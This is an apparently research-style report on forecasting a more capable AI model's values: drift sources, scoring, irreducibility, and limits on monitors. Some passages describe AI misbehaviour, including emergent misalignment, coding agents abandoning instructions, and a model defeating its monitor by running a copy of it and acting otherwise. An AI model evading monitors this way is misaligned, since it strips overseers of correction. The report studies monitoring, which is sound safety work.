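# Whether forecasting a more capable model's future values requires an equally capable monitor

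## What it means to forecast a model's values

Forecasting an AI model's values means estimating now how likely the model will be to favour different outcomes in the future. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks with software tools. A model's inclinations are separate from its abilities, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argues that risk depends more and more on those inclinations as models act with greater autonomy. A developer who foresaw that a model's values would get worse could change the training data or delay a release before anyone was harmed.

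The monitor is the person, program or AI model that makes the forecast, and the monitored model is the one whose future values are being forecast. The monitored model is often the more capable of the two, since a laboratory's newest model usually outperforms the older models that might check on it. One view is that the forecast requires as much computation or insight as the monitored model has, so a weaker monitor must fail. Another is that values are coarse and change slowly, so a monitor can forecast them without reproducing the model's thinking.

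### Values as something measurable

In this report, a model's values are the stable dispositions that determine which outcomes it favours across many situations. Researchers measure them through the model's choices, so the definition applies whether or not the model has feelings or wants anything.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, showed them to 23 language models in pairs, and made each model pick one. They repeated each question with the order swapped and recorded how often the model chose each side. Then they fitted a utility to every outcome, a number for how much the model favours it, with some random spread. Write $u_a$ for the average utility of outcome $a$ and $v_a$ for its variance, and likewise for outcome $b$. The model then picks $a$ over $b$ with probability

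$$q_{ab} = \Phi\left(\frac{u_a-u_b}{\sqrt{v_a+v_b}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so two outcomes with equal average utility are equally likely to be preferred. A good fit means that the choices follow one consistent ranking. The largest models showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

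Fitting a ranking to choices already made is a fairly weak test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 statements from the same collection and wrote each in seven versions, from the weakest to the strongest form of whatever makes it desirable. A model that prefers a statement to some fixed alternative should prefer a stronger version at least as often. With its reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 kept the whole seven-step order in 58.6% of comparisons, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 74.3%. The test is harsh, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. The results should still worry anyone who hopes to forecast values, because a monitor has little to extrapolate from if a disposition does not survive a slight change of wording. These figures also give no reason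 to expect more capable models to be more consistent.

### Where changes come from

A model's value trajectory is the course of its values over time. Value drift is an unintended change in those values. A developer who retrains a model to refuse more requests changes its values on purpose, so this is not drift. Changes in values have at least three sources, which give the monitor different evidence to examine.

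Further training is the most familiar way a model's values change. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can change the model far more than the developer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on data with only a narrow flaw starts to misbehave broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict this result. Material for a forecast was available, because a fine-tuning dataset exists before the training run and anyone with access can read it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a network's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

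The context a model accumulates during use can change its behavior even though its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a period of debate or reading. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model that was deliberately arguing with it. It changed 13.5% of its positions on political questions after only reading long political texts. The behavior of coding agents also shifts during a task. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), they tend to violate an instruction more as context accumulates, and they abandon instructions that conflict with security or privacy much more readily than instructions that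 protect either.

A change of that sort may vanish when the session ends, but persistent memory would let it last. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an agent that decides "people" includes some animals or AIs and stores that conclusion. Its commitment to being helpful and harmless to people keeps the same wording but now covers those animals or AIs too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety institutes test a fixed snapshot, whereas a model that learns while it serves users keeps changing. A monitor forecasting such a model's values has to guess at experiences that nobody has yet recorded.

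The third source, and the most speculative, is the model's own reasoning about what to value. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization* describes how a model might replace separate rules against stealing and cheating with a single principle against harming others, which would also apply to cases the rules didn't cover. Its author doubts that drift is a real problem in current models. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) defines a property as reflectively stable if the AI would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. The paper reports signs that preferences become less stable as models grow more capable, but the relevant comparison was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date.

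More recent evidence seems to show more stability. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, in 54 separate runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in the prompts, even in a GPT-4o run with 101 revisions. But what the prompts said is limited evidence of how the models would act. Geng and colleagues found that after debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its choices of action. A monitor that tracked only the statements would have missed much of this change.

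### The forecasting task

Let $m$ be a fixed measure of the monitored model's dispositions, such as the share of test questions on which it picks a harmful option, and let $m_s$ be the value of that measure at time $s$. At time $t$ the monitor holds some information $I_t$: perhaps the weights, the training data, transcripts of past use, or only a few of these. It states

$$p = P(m_{t+h} > \theta \mid I_t),$$

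the probability that the measure will lie above a threshold $\theta$ after a further time $h$. When $t+h$ arrives, somebody applies the measure and records $y=1$ if it has crossed the threshold and $y=0$ if it has not. Everyone must settle $m$, $\theta$ and $h$ beforehand. Otherwise a monitor that warned of "worse values" could claim success after almost any change.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set up a forecast of whether fine-tuning will make a model more misaligned. For each kind of misbehaviour, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned answer and sampled 20 responses to each question. The measure is the share of misaligned answers. The event occurs if fine-tuning raises that share by a statistically significant amount that is also larger than the change harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The horizon is one training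 run, and the forecaster must make its prediction before the run starts.

The threshold for counting a change in values affects how many changes a monitor has to forecast. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares the values of simulated personas in their first two conversations with their values over the whole history. With Gemma-4-E4B playing the personas, 6.4% drifted under strict scoring and 2.4% under lenient scoring, so a monitor held to the strict standard would have more than twice as many changes to forecast from the same conversations. The personas are roles assigned to the model, so these figures are only weak evidence about its own values.

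Detection is easier than forecasting. A detector applies the measure at time $t+h$ and compares the result with an earlier one, which doesn't require an explanation of why the values changed. This may well be enough if the change is caught before the model acts on it. But by then the changed model exists, and somebody has to find and repair it. Chen and colleagues have this drawback in mind when they contrast their task with audits of the finished model.

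Predicting a single action is a different task from predicting how often a model will misbehave, and usually a harder one. The test just described uses 4,000 sampled answers for each kind of misbehaviour. A monitor could correctly predict that the share of bad answers will rise from 2% to 10% without knowing which answers will be bad. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates how often a model will misbehave after release. In Vingean uncertainty, too, an observer is unsure of a smarter agent's next action but fairly sure of the outcome it will bring about. But if one rare act could do most of the damage, people most want to know whether that act will happen, and an accurate forecast of the average can't be used to predict it.

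### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a monitor gives the following probabilities that five models will cross a threshold within three months. The numbers are invented.

| Monitored model | Forecast probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | crossed |
| B | 0.6 | did not cross |
| C | 0.4 | crossed |
| D | 0.2 | did not cross |
| E | 0.1 | did not cross |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Here the squared differences are 0.04, 0.36, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, so the score is 0.162, and lower is better. A monitor that always forecast 0.5 would score 0.25, and one that always forecast the true overall rate, two in five, would score 0.24.

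AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a case that occurred above one that did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two models crossed and three did not, which makes six pairs. The monitor orders five of them correctly and gets C and B the wrong way round, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC does not measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If the monitor halved all its forecasts, its AUROC would stay the same, but its Brier score would worsen to 0.22.

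Balanced accuracy requires yes-or-no predictions. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor flags A and B. It catches one of the two models that crossed (50%) and clears two of the three that did not (67%), so its balanced accuracy is the average, 58%. Its plain accuracy is three out of five, the same as a monitor that always predicts "no". That monitor's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the score for guessing. The difference matters in practice because only about 22% of cases in Chen and colleagues' test set were positive, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 78% of the time. The cut-off also matters. At 0.3, the invented monitor would also have correctly flagged C, raising its balanced accuracy to 83%.

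### What "equally capable" can mean

People who say that a monitor must be as capable as the monitored model may have any of three things in mind.

A monitor's capability can refer to its computing power, the number of operations it can carry out before the forecast is due, or to its problem-solving skill, how hard a problem it can solve with the resources it has. The capability gap is the monitored model's lead in problem-solving skill, not in computing power. An old model running on ten thousand processors may use far more computation than a new model running on a few, and still fail to find a proof that the new one finds immediately.

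A monitor and the model it monitors can also differ in knowledge. The monitor may know less about the world but more about the model itself, because a developer can read training records and inspect weights that the model never sees in ordinary use. An advantage of one kind can sometimes make up for a lack of another. For example, a monitor with access to the weights and enough processors can run a copy of the model through a test, in effect using the model's skill in place of its own.

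### Three versions of the claim

Let $S(g,h)$ be the best forecasting score any monitor can reach across a capability gap $g$ at horizon $h$, with computing power and information held constant. The claim that a monitor must be as capable as the model it monitors has a strong form and a graded form. A rival claim attributes the difficulty of forecasting to something other than the capability gap.

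The impossibility claim is that a weaker monitor cannot forecast at all, so for every $g$ above zero, $S$ is no better than the score for always predicting the overall rate. The decay claim is that as $g$ grows, a weaker monitor loses either accuracy or lead time, which is the longest horizon at which it still reaches an agreed score. The competing other-limits claim is that capability rarely limits the forecast. If so, $S$ barely changes with $g$ over the range that matters, and better information or a better method would change it much more.

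A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states substantially faster than by running every step. If a model's values developed this way, that would support an impossibility claim about computing power, but it would leave open whether the monitor needs equal skill. The argument from insight does concern skill, because the monitor may have to think of the same considerations as a smarter model to foresee where that model's reasoning about its values will end. This argument is strongest for changes that come from the model's own reasoning and much weaker for changes that come from a dataset anyone can read. If values are coarse and slow-moving, the impossibility claim is probably false, but the decay claim could still be true.

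Experiments can separate the three claims. One reliable success across a real capability gap would refute the general form of the impossibility claim, while testing the decay claim requires repeating the same task at several gap sizes. To test the other-limits claim, researchers have to keep the gap constant and change the monitor's information or method. Experts' failure to foresee emergent misalignment is some evidence for this last claim, since it would be odd to attribute that failure to the models being smarter than the experts. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable of their target models for testing. Those five were more capable than the models whose results had trained the forecasting system, but weaker than the frontier models tried as forecasters, so the study did not test whether those forecasters could predict a more capable model.

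## The argument that prediction costs as much as running the system

The claim that a monitor needs as much computing power as the model it monitors draws on the study of very simple programs. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, developed the underlying idea in the 1980s and made it central to his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Scientists often use shortcuts to predict what a system will do. For example, if a single planet orbits a star, a formula gives its position in a thousand years with about as much work as its position tomorrow. Wolfram conjectured that most complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that they allow no such shortcut.

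In its strongest form, the argument starts from the premise that a system that follows rules and anyone who predicts it are both carrying out computations. On equally fast hardware, the predictor can finish first only by reaching the same result in fewer operations, which is possible if the system does a lot of repetitive work. But according to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is already as powerful a computer as any that could be built. If so, the predictor has no more powerful kind of computation available, and it can use faster hardware but can't skip steps. This holds even if the predictor knows the rules and the starting state perfectly, whereas chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to predict because small measurement errors grow.

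Mathematicians have proved something close to this for programs in general. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that nobody can speed up a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, across all programs by more than a small factor that grows with the square of a logarithm. So no predictor can be much faster than the program it predicts in every case. But a particular program may still have a shortcut, and a monitor only has to forecast a particular model.

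### Two simple automata

Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells, and at every step each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each of these, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, numbered 0 to 255.

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise white. Under rule 30, a cell with a white left neighbour turns black if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and a cell with a black left neighbour turns black only if both of those are white. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the two rules give these rows:

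| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Call the position of the starting cell 0, and let $\binom{t}{k}$ be the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $t$. The cell at step $t$ and position $2k-t$ is black exactly when $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd, and the cells in between are white. The reason is that each of these numbers is the sum of two from the step before,

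$$\binom{t}{k} = \binom{t-1}{k-1} + \binom{t-1}{k},$$

and a sum of two numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd. That is rule 90 over again, with "odd" in place of "black".

We can tell whether $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd without calculating it, by comparing $t$ and $k$ in binary. It is odd exactly when $t$ has a 1 in every place where $k$ has one. For example, step 6 is 110 in binary. For $k=2$, or 010, the only 1 is in the middle place, where 6 also has a 1, so $\binom{6}{2}=15$ is odd and the cell at position −2 is black. For $k=1$, or 001, the only 1 is in the last place, where 6 has a 0, so $\binom{6}{1}=6$ is even and the cell at position −4 is white.

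Calculating a cell's value at step one million directly takes at most twenty comparisons of binary digits, whereas running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, calculating the whole row directly takes time proportional to $n$, the number of steps, while simulating it takes time proportional to $n^2$.

Rule 30 is as short as rule 90, but its rows look random, and nobody seems to have found a comparable formula for it. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten reported in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) that there was no known shortcut for computing its cells without running it. A shortcut might still exist. They note that Wolfram doesn't seem to take a position on whether irreducible systems have no shortcuts or just none that anyone has found, and they prefer to read irreducibility as a limit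 on our knowledge.

### What a formal definition requires

Irreducibility is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye object that it is too strict to call a system irreducible only if computing state $n$ requires computing all the earlier states. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and then correct only the last one. It would never produce the system's actual earlier states, but it would hardly count as a shortcut.

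They also tried measuring how much computation each state contains, but gave this up because some functions only output 0 or 1, and a single digit can't contain much computation, however long it took to find. This matters for forecasts of values, which often come down to a yes or no. A short answer can still take a lot of computation to find, as with the colour of one cell in rule 30.

Their final definition has four steps. Let $E_n$ be the state of the system after $n$ steps.

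1. A simulator is a program that finds $E_n$ for every $n$ and writes out $E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_{n-1}$ in order on the way.
2. An efficient simulator is one that no other simulator beats by more than a constant factor. Let $T_{\text{eff}}(n)$ be the number of operations it needs.
3. An approximate simulator is a program that writes out a series of clues $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ in order, where one fixed decoder can turn each clue $r_i$ into the true state $E_i$. Decoding has to be cheap. As $n$ grows, its cost must become negligible beside $T_{\text{eff}}(n)/n$, the average cost of one simulated step.
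4. The system is irreducible if every program that finds $E_n$ for every $n$ is an approximate simulator.

From this they prove that no program can be substantially faster than running the system. If $M$ is any program that finds every $E_n$, and $T_M(n)$ is the number of operations it takes, then for some constant $c$ and all large $n$,

$$T_{\text{eff}}(n) \le c\,T_M(n).$$

Since the system is irreducible, $M$ must produce clues to the system's true states as it runs. The proof builds a second program that does the same as $M$ but pauses at each clue to run the decoder and write down the true state. This second program is a simulator, so it can't be faster than the efficient simulator by more than a constant factor. The pauses add almost nothing to its running time, so the same limit applies to $M$.

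Rule 90 does not meet the definition, because the binomial formula gives row $n$ without producing anything from which the earlier rows could be recovered. Zwirn and Delahaye list rule 30 as an open problem, because nobody had proved whether it meets the definition.

The theorem is weaker than the slogan "you have to run it" in two respects. First, it concerns programs that work for every $n$, so it sets no minimum amount of computation for any single forecast. A program that just prints the right answer for one $n$ is trivially fast, though a monitor that doesn't know the answer yet can't identify that program. Second, the theorem allows for a constant factor, so a monitor that needed only a hundredth of the operations at every horizon would not contradict it. That difference could be all that matters to a developer who wants to know in January what a training run will produce in April.

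### From automata to values

Training looks like the kind of process that Wolfram had in mind. Let $w_s$ be the model's weights after $s$ updates and $d_s$ the batch of data used for the next one. In its simplest form, each update is

$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \eta\, g(w_s, d_s),$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The direction depends on the current weights, so the trainer can't calculate the thousandth update without having the weights that the first 999 produced. Reasoning has a similar structure. A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. When a model acts in the world, its actions also change what it meets next.

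In the argument about values, the model's measured values at time $s$ are a function of its state, $m_s = m(w_s)$, or of its weights and accumulated context together. If the sequence of states is irreducible, nobody can find a later state substantially faster than by going through the whole sequence. A monitor that needs this state to forecast the model's values therefore has to do about as much computation as the full run. If it has less computing power than the process it is forecasting, it will finish its forecast after the values have already changed.

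Equal computing power wouldn't be enough either, if the aim is to give a warning. Suppose the monitor can run the process $r$ times as fast as it unfolds, and both start together. A change due after time $h$ then shows up in the monitor's run at time $h/r$, which leaves a warning of

$$h\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

A monitor that runs at the same speed as training ($r=1$) would give no warning. One that runs twice as fast would give six weeks' notice on a three-month training run. So if values did develop irreducibly, a useful monitor would need more computing power than the process it monitors.

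Zwirn and Delahaye suggest an even bolder application, to consciousness. If the process that leads from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, they write, there could be no way to understand consciousness, because understanding something means being able to predict or at least anticipate its final state. The same conclusion would follow for an AI model's values only if the process that produces them were irreducible and the monitor needed to predict their exact state, and neither premise is secure.

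### An unproved assumption

Irreducibility was an open question even for an automaton whose rule fits on eight lines, so it would be odd to be confident that training a network with billions of weights is irreducible. Researchers also disagree about which automata have been proven irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in their 2004 physics paper *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call rule 110 the only elementary automaton with a proof, but Zwirn and Delahaye list it as unproved.

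Israeli and Goldenfeld mean something different by "irreducibility" than Zwirn and Delahaye do. Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so no method can answer every question about what it will eventually do, such as whether a given pattern ever dies out. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, adopts this as its working sense of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter requirement concerns how much computation it takes to reach step $n$ from a given start, and universality alone doesn't show that a system meets it. The stricter version is the relevant one for monitoring, because a developer wants to know about a particular model after a particular training run and doesn't need a method that covers every possible model for all time.

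Some of the pessimism about language models comes from chaos instead. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, considers a predictor that knows a system's starting state only to within an error $\varepsilon$. If errors grow in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, the prediction stays within a tolerance $\delta$ for a time of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only a fixed amount to this horizon. Ganguly suggests that language models drift over long outputs for a similar reason, but calls this reading "illustrative rather than empirical". The formula also concerns missing information more than limited computing power. A monitor with an exact digital copy of the weights has no measurement error in them, although it may still lack information about the data and conversations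 to come.

The assumption may still be true, and it is quite plausible that nobody will ever find a formula for the exact weights at the end of a long training run. The weaker premise is that forecasting the model's values requires knowing those exact weights.

### Exact states and coarse descriptions

Physicists routinely predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether something similar works for automata with complex behaviour. Using a method known as coarse-graining, they looked for coarse descriptions that follow simple rules of their own.

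They first divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells. A block can be in $2^N$ states. To find how blocks change, they run the automaton for $N$ steps from every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. Call this block rule $f$. So far they have lost no information. Then they choose a map $\pi$ that lumps block states together, so that several different blocks count as the same coarse cell. The attempt succeeds if there is a coarse rule $F$ with

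$$\pi\big(f(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big) = F\big(\pi(x_1),\pi(x_2),\pi(x_3)\big)$$

for all blocks $x_1, x_2, x_3$. In words, two arrangements that look alike at the coarse level must still look alike after the automaton has run. It then makes no difference whether one runs the full automaton and blurs the result, or blurs the starting row and runs the coarse rule. If the condition fails, they try another block size or another way of lumping.

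Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random, and it may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The resulting coarse rule is rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink by one coarse cell at each end per coarse step. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only arise where there were five in a row one step earlier. Five black blocks in a row shrink to three, then one, then none, disappearing after three coarse steps, or nine steps of the original automaton. One can predict this without computing the messy pattern that rule 146 creates around them.

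They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules this way. Rule 30 was among the sixteen failures. They didn't know whether a larger search would have succeeded on these or whether there was a deeper obstacle. In the 2006 paper, they argue that the probability of finding a coarse description should approach one as the blocks grow.

The method can discard two kinds of information. Some details make no difference to the automaton's later behaviour, and dropping these leaves the coarse rule as complex as the original. Other details do affect later behaviour, sometimes without limit in space or time, but never in a way that shows at the coarse level. Israeli and Goldenfeld got from a complicated rule to a simple one only by dropping details of this second kind. The simple rule can't predict the fine pattern, but it forecasts the coarse one with a fraction of the computation.

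A coarse forecast can also be worthless. The cellular automaton Rule 110, which they regard as proven irreducible, never produces the pattern 01010, so that pattern can only occur in the starting row. Marking each block of five cells black if it has this pattern and white otherwise gives a coarse picture that turns entirely white after one step and stays white. This description is perfectly predictable but conveys almost nothing. When they tried to keep more detail by using blocks of six cells, they could reduce the 64 block states only to 63. A monitor could similarly choose a measure of values that hardly ever changes, forecast it very accurately, and miss the changes that matter.

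Zenil and colleagues doubt that anyone can know, without running the system, that a coarse prediction will keep working for all starting conditions and any number of steps. This seems too strong a criticism of the automata results, because Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition covers every arrangement of three blocks. There are finitely many arrangements, so someone can check them all, and a coarse rule that passes will hold for any number of steps. The objection is much more serious for an AI model. Nobody can check every possible set of weights, so a monitor would have to rely on regularities seen in past training runs, and these could stop holding in the next one.

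The condition also gives a useful test of whether measured values are the right coarse description. In the simplest case there would be a function $G$ such that

$$m_{s+1} = G(m_s, d_s),$$

so that the current score and the next batch of data determine the next score. That would fail if two models had the same score today, went through the same training and came out with different scores. The monitor would then need to know something more about the models. Zhang and colleagues' finding that internal activity before fine-tuning could predict later alignment scores suggests where it might look. A monitor doesn't need the exact equality that Israeli and Goldenfeld insisted on, either. A rule that held approximately, for the length of one training run, would be good enough for a forecast with honest probabilities.

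So even if a model's exact weights are irreducible, its values may not be hard to forecast, since values are a coarse property. They could still be hard to forecast because some systems, such as rule 30, may have no simple coarse description, or none that anyone can find.

### Computing power without understanding

Even where irreducibility holds, it has little bearing on the capability gap, because the theorem is about the number of operations required, not how clever the program or person carrying them out has to be.

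Somebody with no mathematical talent can work out rule 30 with a pencil by looking up each group of three cells in the rule's table. With enough time and paper, the same person could execute a chess program by hand and produce moves they could not have found or explained themselves. Similarly, a weaker monitor can reproduce a more capable model's outputs by running a copy of its weights, as long as it also has the processors and the inputs. A brilliant monitor with few processors is worse off. If rule 30 is irreducible, computing its millionth row takes roughly a trillion cell updates, however capable the monitor is.

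Skill helps when a shortcut exists but hasn't been found. A person can study rule 90's triangles for a long time before thinking of binomial coefficients, but once the formula is known, anyone can apply it by comparing binary digits. The argument from irreducibility therefore gives only weak support to the claim that the monitor must be equally capable. If values develop irreducibly, the monitor needs computing power, which extra skill can't replace. If a shortcut exists, skill may help find it, but forecasting then takes less computation than running the system.

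After simulating the model, the monitor still has to infer the model's values from the simulated text, code and decisions. For some measures, this is easy. If the test consists of multiple-choice questions with one harmful option each, a few lines of code can count the harmful answers, and the monitor doesn't need to understand them. But if the model writes a long program and the misbehaviour is a subtle security hole, a weak monitor could have the complete output and still miss the problem. More computing power wouldn't help in that case, because the monitor would lack the understanding needed to recognise the flaw.

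A monitor that forecasts a model's values by running the model needs the right inputs. To repeat a training run, it needs the training data. To simulate the next six months of use, it needs conversations that haven't taken place yet, which a more capable monitor would lack too. Running the model on made-up conversations gives an estimate, not an exact forecast, and it would take experiments to find out how well that works.

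### Wolpert's theorems

A different family of results appears to limit monitors even more. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, proved that no device in the universe can be sure of predicting everything about it. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the clearest version. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A predicting device is a pair of functions on $U$, called $X$ and $Y$. $X$ gives the device's setup, including the question put to it, and $Y$ gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can predict a quantity if, for each question of the form "Will the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees the right answer in every history where the device is set up that way.

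The proof that every device fails somewhere takes one line. Let the quantity be the device's own answer $Y$, and ask whether that answer will be no. To be right, the device has to say yes exactly when it says no:

$$Y(u) = -Y(u).$$

No setup can achieve that, because $Y$ is never zero. This is a diagonal argument, which shows that a supposedly complete method fails by using the method's own output to build a counterexample. Alan Turing used one to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will halt.

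The question doesn't have to mention the device explicitly. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) describes a computer that must give its answer at time $t$, in a universe that follows strict laws. Let $H$ be the set of states that the universe could reach at some later time if the computer displays yes at time $t$. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside $H$ at that later time. If it displays yes, the universe will be in $H$, and if it displays no, the universe will be outside $H$, so either answer is wrong. Loading the correct answer into the computer beforehand doesn't help.

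The proof doesn't depend on how powerful the device is. It holds even for a computer with infinite speed, or one that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. Adding more predictors and a supervisor to choose between them doesn't avoid the result, because the whole team counts as one device and has its own unanswerable question. The theorem therefore can't support the view that a monitor must be as capable as the model it monitors, since it applies in the same way whether the monitor is weaker, equal or far superior.

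Wolpert's theorem also allows many useful forecasts. Wolpert points out that the limits often don't matter in practice, because we usually care about a particular set of questions. For any single quantity, some possible device can predict it. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of being right, so a monitor that was right about a model's values 99% of the time would not violate it.

Two predictors that try to forecast each other face a further limit. Wolpert shows in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I* that they can't both always succeed, provided that the way one is set up doesn't restrict how the other can be set up. Suppose each answers yes or no, and the first tries to match the second's answer while the second tries to give the opposite of the first's. Their answers can't both match and differ, so one of them must fail. The result also covers a computer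 and its exact copy, so making the predictors equally capable doesn't remove the limit.

These theorems become relevant to monitoring when the monitored model can see the forecast. If the monitor announces whether the model will pick option A, and the model does the opposite of whatever it reads, every announcement will be false. This is true for a monitor of any ability, even one that understands the model perfectly and privately predicts its choice correctly.

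Not every reaction to a forecast is so perverse. Wolpert rejects the claim that a prediction can never allow for the effect of its subject learning it, since engineers who design adaptive controllers deal with that sort of feedback all the time. For probabilities the idea is simple. Let $\rho(p)$ be the rate at which the model will misbehave after it reads a forecast of $p$. The forecast is correct if

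$$p = \rho(p).$$

A model might misbehave in 30% of cases if it read a forecast of 0%, and less often as the forecast rises, so that its rate of misbehavior is $\rho(p) = 0.3 - 0.5p$ when the forecast is $p$. A forecast of 30% would then be wrong, because the model would misbehave only 15% of the time, but a forecast of 20% would come true. Some forecast between 0 and 1 will come true whenever the model's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. There may be none if the reaction jumps, for example if the model always misbehaves when the forecast is below one half and never does otherwise.

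Developers react to forecasts as well. If they delay a release because of a warning, the harm may never occur, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. So the monitor should forecast what would happen if nobody acted on its warning, and evaluators should score it on cases where nobody acted.

The easiest way to keep a model from deliberately contradicting a forecast is not to show it the forecast. But a capable model might work out the forecast itself, especially if the monitor is an older program whose weights anyone can download. It could run a copy of the monitor, get its prediction and do something else. The same method would work against a monitor as capable as the model, if the model could get a copy. Keeping the monitor's weights secret, or giving the monitor evidence that the model can't access, would do more to prevent this than making the monitor more capable.

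## The argument that foreseeing a smarter model's values takes its insight

A monitor that runs a copy of the monitored model can use the model's skill. If the monitor has to rely on its own reasoning, it may need the same insight as the model.

The argument usually starts with a chess example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. If they could have predicted its every move, they could have played just as well by making those moves themselves. So by building a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

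*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, makes the more general claim that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when the task is too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer whose editor once rejected a story about a superhuman mind because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Simple games are an exception. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a person who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can always force a draw, however clever the opponent.

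The argument also depends on the fact that a chess player who knows the right move needs no further skill to make it. Prediction doesn't always bring ability, since someone can correctly predict a sprinter's time without being able to run that fast.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of a claim and shows that this can't be true. The proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) has four steps:

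1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step works only if the person can predict every decision. Someone who predicts 99 of 100 decisions can match those 99, but the one they miss may be the one that takes genius. So the proof rules out only complete and exact prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. That would be a form of the decay claim, but he offers no measurements to support it.

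The proof fails if we replace "decisions" with "values". A beginner can know exactly how Deep Blue ranks outcomes (a win over a draw, and a draw over a loss), and can even share those preferences, but will still play badly. Knowing an agent's goals doesn't give anyone the skill to achieve them. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to foresee an agent's specific actions "even if we know terminal goals", meaning the things it wants for their own sake. His proof therefore doesn't address whether a monitor can forecast those goals.

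### Predicting outcomes from a goal

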